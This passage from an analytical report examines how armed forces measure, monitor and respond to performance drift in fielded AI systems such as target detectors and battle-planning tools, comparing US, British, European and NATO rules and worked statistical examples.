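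An experiment can also favour the machine by what it compares the machine with. In DASH 3, an Air Force trial of AI for battle planning in 2025, seven development teams worked with American, British and Canadian operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97% of the best machine's courses of action met the same standard.

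That gap is impressive, but it is between the best tools and typical human performance. Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, does not say how many plans there were or how they were scored. The organisers also added weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

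A unit would also use the tool differently than the headline comparison suggests. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave operators a starting point. If staff need six minutes to finish a plan that the machine drafts in one, the time to decision is seven minutes, which is still far less than 19. A commander needs to know the quality of the finished plan.

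The unit should decide in advance which comparison would lead it to keep, restrict or retire the detector. Otherwise, it could later pick a baseline that the detector beats. CDAO asks AI teams whether they have set clear indicators for retiring a capability.

### Targets per day

Armed forces often report how much work an AI system gets through, because the software counts it automatically. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits the Maven Smart System with letting a 20-person team in the 18th Airborne Corps do targeting work that took a team of 2,000 in 2003. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools can reduce processes that take hours or days to seconds. Both claims concern throughput, the amount of work completed in a given time. Higher throughput is a real military advantage, since a correct target that arrives too late is of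 little use, but throughput does not measure how many targets are correct.

Suppose a headquarters processes 1,000 targets a day, of which 95% are correct. After adding software, it processes 5,000 a day, of which 90% are correct. The number of correct targets rises almost fivefold, from 950 to 4,500 a day, but the number of errors rises tenfold, from 50 to 500. These errors matter far more on a strike list than on a list for further surveillance.

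Reviewers also have limited capacity. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), people worked through a decision tree to classify objects as hostile or not in two-minute rounds. A simple model matched the results from 18 samples fairly well. People needed 12 seconds per task, so they could finish 10 in a round, and the system classified any remaining tasks at random.

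If reviewers are right 90% of the time on the tasks they complete, the effect of a heavier load is:

| Tasks in two minutes | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 24 | 16 | 0.60 |

Throughput rises fourfold from the first row to the last, while errors rise sixteenfold. A real headquarters would probably not settle the excess decisions by chance. It might postpone them or approve them without a proper check. If it approved them that way, the error rate would depend on the software.

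The software can also produce more options than anyone can use. In DASH 2, an earlier trial in the same Air Force series, machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, according to *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley, 2025). Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, but the Air Force described the software as only about as accurate as humans. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would reportedly have raised that above 90%.

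Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At 70% validity, 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and a planner would need five hours to check all 300 at one minute each. The commander will carry out only a few, so a better measure of the tool would be how often the option the commander chooses is valid and how long the staff take to reach it.

For targets, a headquarters could draw a weekly random sample from everything the software processed, including candidates that reviewers rejected, and have a separate team check them against fresh intelligence. It could then report the number of correct and incorrect targets next to the daily total. The team would need enough time to check each one properly, and the sample would have to be large enough to detect a change in the error rate. If 5% of targets are normally wrong, the formula used for the detector shows that the team would need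 to check about 221 targets to detect a rise to 10% with 90% power.

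## What defence rules require after fielding and what is done in practice

Random audits and planted vehicles can show that a detector has fallen below its approved recall, but someone has to order the work and pay for it. American rules require the program manager to plan for this, but let the manager decide how often to check and how far performance may fall before testers return.

### The American duties

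The main duty is in paragraph 3.7.a(14) of the Department of Defense instruction on operational testing. The program manager must work with the operational test agency to develop a process, metrics and trigger criteria for evaluating drift or degradation. The duty lasts throughout operations and sustainment. The instruction's two examples of triggers are the passage of time and a substantial change in the operational environment, including a change of mission. The criteria should be clear and quantifiable so that testers can use their resources efficiently.

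The paragraph sets no thresholds of its own, which is reasonable because the instruction covers everything from missiles to billing software. A manager responsible for the vehicle detector might choose these:

| Trigger | Threshold | Who learns of it first | Delay after a move to snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A tenth of a week's flying is over terrain absent from the tests | Using unit | Less than a week |
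| Input drift | PSI above 0.25 | Monitoring software | Hours |
| Measured recall | CUSUM score of 14, with four confirmed vehicles a week | Whoever confirms the vehicles | About 7 weeks on average |
| Time | 90 days since the last evaluation | Program office | Up to 90 days |
| Mission | Reports go to a new kind of user | Commander | Does not apply |

The triggers that respond fastest to snow need no ground truth, but they would miss new camouflage. The recall trigger would respond to new camouflage, but only as fast as someone can confirm vehicles. The 90-day trigger is there to catch changes that nobody foresaw, and it works only if the evaluation includes a new measurement in the field, not just a rerun of the original test images.

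Meeting a trigger leads to an evaluation. Paragraph 3.7.a(14) does not restrict use in the meantime, so the unit could keep flying the detector over snow while the testers prepare. The testers do not always have to wait for a dedicated trial, because the instruction requires test agencies to use training and exercises as much as possible. An exercise with a tracker on every vehicle would provide the ground truth.

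The Department of Defense manual on testing AI adds more specific duties:

- Paragraph 3.7.a(3) requires the program manager to plan how to sustain the system after deployment. The plan must include the criteria that will trigger new tests and reports on the fielded system's performance.
- Paragraph 4.1.a(9) requires the test strategy to include the metrics that testers will need to evaluate again, for instance because of a new sensor, a new data feed or a change in the threat.
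- Paragraph 4.1.a(11) requires a monitoring plan that identifies changes to the design or environment that may call for more testing.
- Paragraph 4.3.b(5) requires test organisations to support the monitoring of the fielded system. Its examples are automatic alerts, systems that disengage the AI, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.
- Paragraph 4.3.b(6) requires the same organisations to "enable timely detection of data drift".

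The manual does not define "timely". It requires a test agency to "support" monitoring and "enable" detection, so the agency has to make both possible but does not have to watch the alarms, and neither paragraph assigns that job to anyone.

A programme could also satisfy the paragraph on data drift with a monitor that examines only the inputs and never measures recall. Paragraph 3.3.c partly closes this gap by requiring test agencies to support the evaluation of any change in effectiveness during operations, including changes caused by model drift or a deliberate update. A careful programme manager would read the two paragraphs together and pay to measure recall, but one short of money could buy the input monitor, write the plan and claim to have met most of the list.

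### Systems the duties reach only in part

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, so its detailed duties do not apply to language models, including those on GenAI.mil. The general duty in paragraph 3.7.a(14) of the instruction still applies, because the instruction covers systems that the department acquires by any of its standard routes and the paragraph makes no exception for generative AI. The manager of a language model that summarises intelligence reports, for example, still needs metrics and trigger criteria but has no approved method for choosing them.

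The exclusion can apply to only part of a platform. If a decision-support system has an object detector and a language model that drafts orders from the detections, the manual covers the detector but not the language model, even though either could cause a mistake in an order.

Managers of urgent and middle-tier programmes must also set triggers, although these programmes are exempt from follow-on testing. A middle-tier system that passes straight into service gets an operational demonstration, which testers plan as if it were a full initial test. If the system's performance falls a year later, the manager has a trigger but no standard test to run in response.

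### Still in force in 2026

Neither document appears to have changed since both took effect on 9 December 2024. As of 5 September 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of instructions, showed no amendment to the instruction. As of 11 July, the department's *DoW Manuals & Publications* showed none to the manual. A new instruction on testing cyber capabilities, which the department issued in July, still requires testers to follow Instruction 5000.98.

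The 2024 instruction still mistakenly refers testers of AI-enabled systems to "DoDM 5000.97", a number that does not appear in the list of manuals. The AI manual is 5000.101, while 5000.97 is an instruction on digital engineering. An experienced tester will find the right document anyway, but a new program manager may not.

The rules around these two documents have changed. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that a new process for setting joint requirements replaced the old one in January 2026, and that the department amended its main acquisition instruction in April. A trigger based on required performance depends on the quality of the requirement, so the new process affects monitoring even though the monitoring paragraphs are the same.

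### Britain, Europe and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024, a month before the American documents took effect. Defence teams must follow this directive, which puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. Under the reliability principle, an AI system must perform within acceptable limits, and the ministry must regularly review and test those limits, particularly when the system learns or moves to a new context.

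A move to snow is a new context, so British policy would call for the detector to be reviewed again. The principle also explicitly covers performance, so it is harder to satisfy with an input monitor alone. But "regularly" is no more precise than "timely", and each team has to turn it into a date and a number. Under JSP 936, each major defence organisation has a named senior officer responsible for its use of AI, whereas the American duty rests with the manager of each programme.

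The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI offers recommendations that no national force has to follow. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to monitor it after sale, but the Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military use, such as a detector built only for armies. A European unit's duties therefore depend on its own country's rules.

NATO's principles of responsible use, which allies adopted in 2021, call for testing and assurance within well-defined uses across a system's whole life. Allies do this through their own procedures or NATO's, and the principles set no interval for testing. The principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

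| Rules | Who measures availability | Who measures mission performance | How often | What a breach leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US readiness reporting (Instruction 3110.05) | The services | Nobody under this rule | Every month | The service must find and address the causes if the six-month average is 25% or more below target |
| US operational testing (Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.101) | Test agencies, as part of suitability | Test agencies, using metrics agreed with the program manager | When a trigger is met | A new evaluation |
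| British AI policy (JSP 936 and the 2022 principles) | Outside its main subject | The team responsible for the system | "Regularly" | Depends on the team's plan |
| European Defence Agency white paper | No duty | No duty | No fixed interval | Nothing binding |
| NATO principles | No specific duty | Allies and NATO bodies | Across the system's life | Users should be able to disengage or deactivate the system |

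Only the American readiness rule sets both a fixed interval and a fixed threshold, and it applies to availability. A service that must report availability by the end of the month will collect the data. Measuring mission performance is easier to postpone, because the deadline depends on a trigger that the programme helped to write.

### What a unit can do after a breach

Suppose an audit confirms that the detector's recall over snow has fallen to 0.65. Retraining may take months. In the meantime, the unit and the program manager can take four kinds of action, and the best one depends on why recall fell and how serious a mistake would be.

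They can narrow the mission. The unit might use the detector over snow to alert patrols but not to support strikes, or use it only over semi-desert. This keeps most of the benefit if the detector performs poorly only in conditions that operators can easily recognise, such as snow. A limit such as "do not use against camouflaged trucks" would be useless because the crew cannot see which trucks it applies to.

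Returning to an earlier version helps when an update caused the drop in performance. If a supplier's update made a detector worse at finding trucks, the old version would restore a patrol's results within minutes. It would not help with a drop caused by snow if the unit had been using the same version all along. The earlier version may also have a security fault that the update fixed. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, it may have retired the old version, so the contract has to secure access to it in advance.

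Manual working means that the crew turns the detector off and watches the video. If the crew is too busy to watch most of the video, this would be worse than keeping the degraded detector. For strikes, manual working could be better, because a commander may accept fewer targets in return for fewer wrong ones. It also depends on skills that the crew may have lost.

Withdrawal makes sense if the system was never good enough or if nobody can find a safe use for it. Special operations troops in Somalia in effect withdrew Maven's first models by disconnecting them without waiting for a decision.

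The Department of Defense manual's examples include disengaging the AI, which leads to manual working, and changing to a "safer mode", which could include a narrower mission. The manual requires test organisations to support these capabilities, but it doesn't specify who decides to use them or what level of performance should prompt their use. A crew that is allowed to switch off a detector but doesn't know when to do so will probably leave it on.

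### A status between up and down

A record that lists a system only as "up" or "down" cannot show most of these actions. A detector counts as up if the unit is allowed to use it for patrols but not for strikes, or if the crew has switched it off to work manually but it would run when switched on. The record shows neither the restriction nor the switch to manual working.

Aircraft units already have the status "partially mission capable", but the monthly count treats those hours as available, and the status depends on a list of subsystems that stand-alone software does not have. A fielded AI system needs a status such as "restricted", with its hours counted separately. Take the 720-hour month in which the detector is down for 5% of the time and the unit spends 240 hours over snow:

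| Status | Hours | Share of the month | Approved use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 456 | 63% | All approved tasks, at a recall of 0.85 |
| Restricted | 228 | 32% | Alerts for patrols only, at a recall of 0.65 |
| Down | 36 | 5% | None |

Availability is still 95%, because the system ran for 684 hours. The commander can now see that the system was under a restriction for a third of those hours. The maintenance staff can see that downtime has not changed, so more spare parts would not help.

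Each log entry should give the reason for the restriction, the measured performance, who imposed it and the conditions for lifting it. It should also give the date the unit discovered the problem and the best estimate of when the problem began. For example, if the audit came three weeks after the move to snow, someone has to recheck the reports from those three weeks, and the log should show which reports these are.

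Bad systems could keep the new status for years if it had no end date, because a program manager would rather report "restricted" than "down". An expiry date would reduce that risk. If nobody had restored the detector within, say, 60 days, officials would have to formally approve the narrower mission or withdraw the system.

### Fewer checkers at the test office

The American duties depend on someone outside the programme reading the plans and questioning the results. For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E approves the test strategy, which should include the monitoring plan. In one year, 92 programmes were removed from the list, so their strategies no longer had an independent reader in the Pentagon, although some of those programmes had finished testing or been cancelled.

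The remaining staff have more programmes to review, with the number per civilian post rising from about 2 in fiscal 2024 to almost 4 a year later. This ratio is a rough measure, since programmes differ greatly in size and the figures omit military staff. It also understates the loss of capacity because, as Military Times reports, Hegseth's order ended the office's contractor support within seven days and abolished all but one of its senior executive posts.

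Staff told the government's auditors that they now handle programmes outside their own fields and that the office is short of expertise in electronic warfare. This shortage matters for AI on drones, because an enemy may jam them before trying anything more elaborate. The staff also warned that the services could use the faster acquisition routes to avoid tests that the law requires. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programmes, but most of these programmes were still not on its list in February 2026.

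The Pentagon says the cuts will reduce costs and improve efficiency. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and promised better readiness and lethality. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". The lack of a confirmed case in the auditors' report offers little reassurance, because an office with too few people to examine a system is also less likely to document its shortfalls.

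The office may face more cuts. Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, an Arabic summary of an article in Responsible Statecraft, reports a proposal to reduce the office's budget by two-thirds in 2027. It also says the Pentagon moved 25 years of test reports off its public website, arguing that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into a map of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible, but the move means outside researchers can no longer easily check whether the department follows its own monitoring rules. Military Times reports critics' warnings that the cuts to the office could lead to expensive mistakes.

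### Faster models and new evaluation bodies

While the test office shrank, the department set shorter deadlines for AI. The January 2026 strategy set up seven leading projects across warfighting, intelligence and administration, including one to find and expand new uses of AI in combat and another to build AI agents for battle management. It also aims to deploy suppliers' newest models within 30 days of release, a target that applies mainly to large general-purpose models. These are largely the systems that the testing manual excludes, so the department's fastest schedule covers the kind of AI with the least developed test procedures.

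Congress responded to a similar concern in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act ordered the Pentagon to form a team from several of its offices to assess AI models and oversee their use. The team was due by June 2026, and a common framework for the assessments is due by June 2027. The act also ordered a steering committee to consider more advanced AI. The framework could give program managers the standard methods they lack for language models. However, a model released in December 2026 would reach its 30-day deadline months before the framework is due.

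DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) describes MYSTIC DEPOT, a March 2026 request from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An evaluation harness is software that runs different AI models through the same tests and scores them the same way. The two offices wanted one that would work on any supplier's model and on classified or isolated networks. They also asked for benchmarks that developers could not easily game.

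The request covers simulated network failures and automated attacks on the model as well as accuracy. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, adds that evaluations must determine whether people working with AI achieve better mission results than either would alone. Experts would compare workload and performance for people alone, AI alone and both together. A unit needs this comparison before it decides whether to keep a degraded detector.

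Companies had 13 days to reply to the request, and no award appears to have been announced. The request is therefore good evidence of what officials thought they lacked in March 2026, but not of what they have now. The tool's "continuous monitoring" component would automatically take in models and evaluate them, so it would be well suited to checking new releases. But it would not detect a change in the field, such as the enemy repainting its trucks, unless someone there collected new images and added them to the benchmark.

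Other projects deal with separate parts of the task. In January 2026 the Army awarded a contract for GUARD, a prototype meant to detect unpredictable behaviour in AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI’s ‘unpredictable behaviors’ and safeguard autonomous systems* (2026). Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that the Navy is paying for repair as well, through Project AMMO, which covers the development, deployment and retraining of models. A budget for retraining lets engineers respond to a fall in performance without waiting for a new programme. Neither contract shows that the resulting monitors or models work in the field.

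### Replace first or verify first

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that the Pentagon should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". For AI, this means that keeping an old model is also dangerous. A unit that waits six months for a fully tested replacement spends that time using a detector that misses 35 vehicles in 100. On this view, replacing a model quickly is itself a remedy, and any fault in the new model will last only until the next one arrives. Maven's recovery in Ukraine gives the argument some support, since new images and algorithms raised scores that testing alone would not have improved.

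Critics reply that nobody can tell whether the replacement is better. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, made this case about four contracts the Pentagon signed with AI companies in 2025. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she argues that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than those contracts allowed. She also judged from published results that the models would probably fall short of normal defence standards for critical uses. Newer models have since replaced the ones she discussed, which weakens that judgement but not her point about testing time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* supports her on the lack of common benchmarks, finding that the department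 has no standardised, enforceable ones for AI safety, especially for open-ended tasks.

A small calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose the old detector has a recall of 0.65 over snow, and the replacement has an 80% chance of a recall of 0.80 and a 20% chance of a recall of 0.45. A unit that installs the replacement at once can expect a recall of 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.73. If testers can identify a bad replacement and the unit then keeps the old detector, expected recall after the test is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.77, but the unit has a recall of only 0.65 while it waits.

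Let T be the number of days until the next model arrives and d the number of days the test takes. Testing first gives the better average if:

0.65d + 0.77(T − d) > 0.73T

This simplifies to d < T/3. If a new model arrives every 180 days, a test is worth waiting for if it takes less than 60 days. If one arrives every 30 days, the test must take less than 10 days. Rapid replacement makes a slow test less worthwhile, which favours the officials, but it also means a department that moves to replacing models every month needs much faster tests.

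The calculation treats every missed vehicle as equally serious and assumes that the test is always right. It suits road alerts better than strikes, where one bad model could do harm that a month of good results would not offset. It also assumes that a bad model's replacement will be good, which the unit cannot know unless someone measures recall.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on how quickly testers can check a new model. If the unit has to confirm vehicles at four a week, even the 36-vehicle test takes nine weeks. If analysts have already labelled 200 vehicles in video over snow, engineers can run the new model on that video in an afternoon. If it finds 160 of them, its recall is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.74 to 0.85, which is enough to show that it beats 0.65 on that video. The supplier must never have seen the footage, and someone has to keep adding to it,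 because older video won't show new camouflage.

The Department of Defense manual already requires each test strategy to describe how the programme will maintain its independent test data, and it envisages that the data will grow over time. With such a collection, the department could replace a model within 30 days and still have some evidence of how the new one performs. Maintaining the collection would take analysts' time every week, even when no new model was due.
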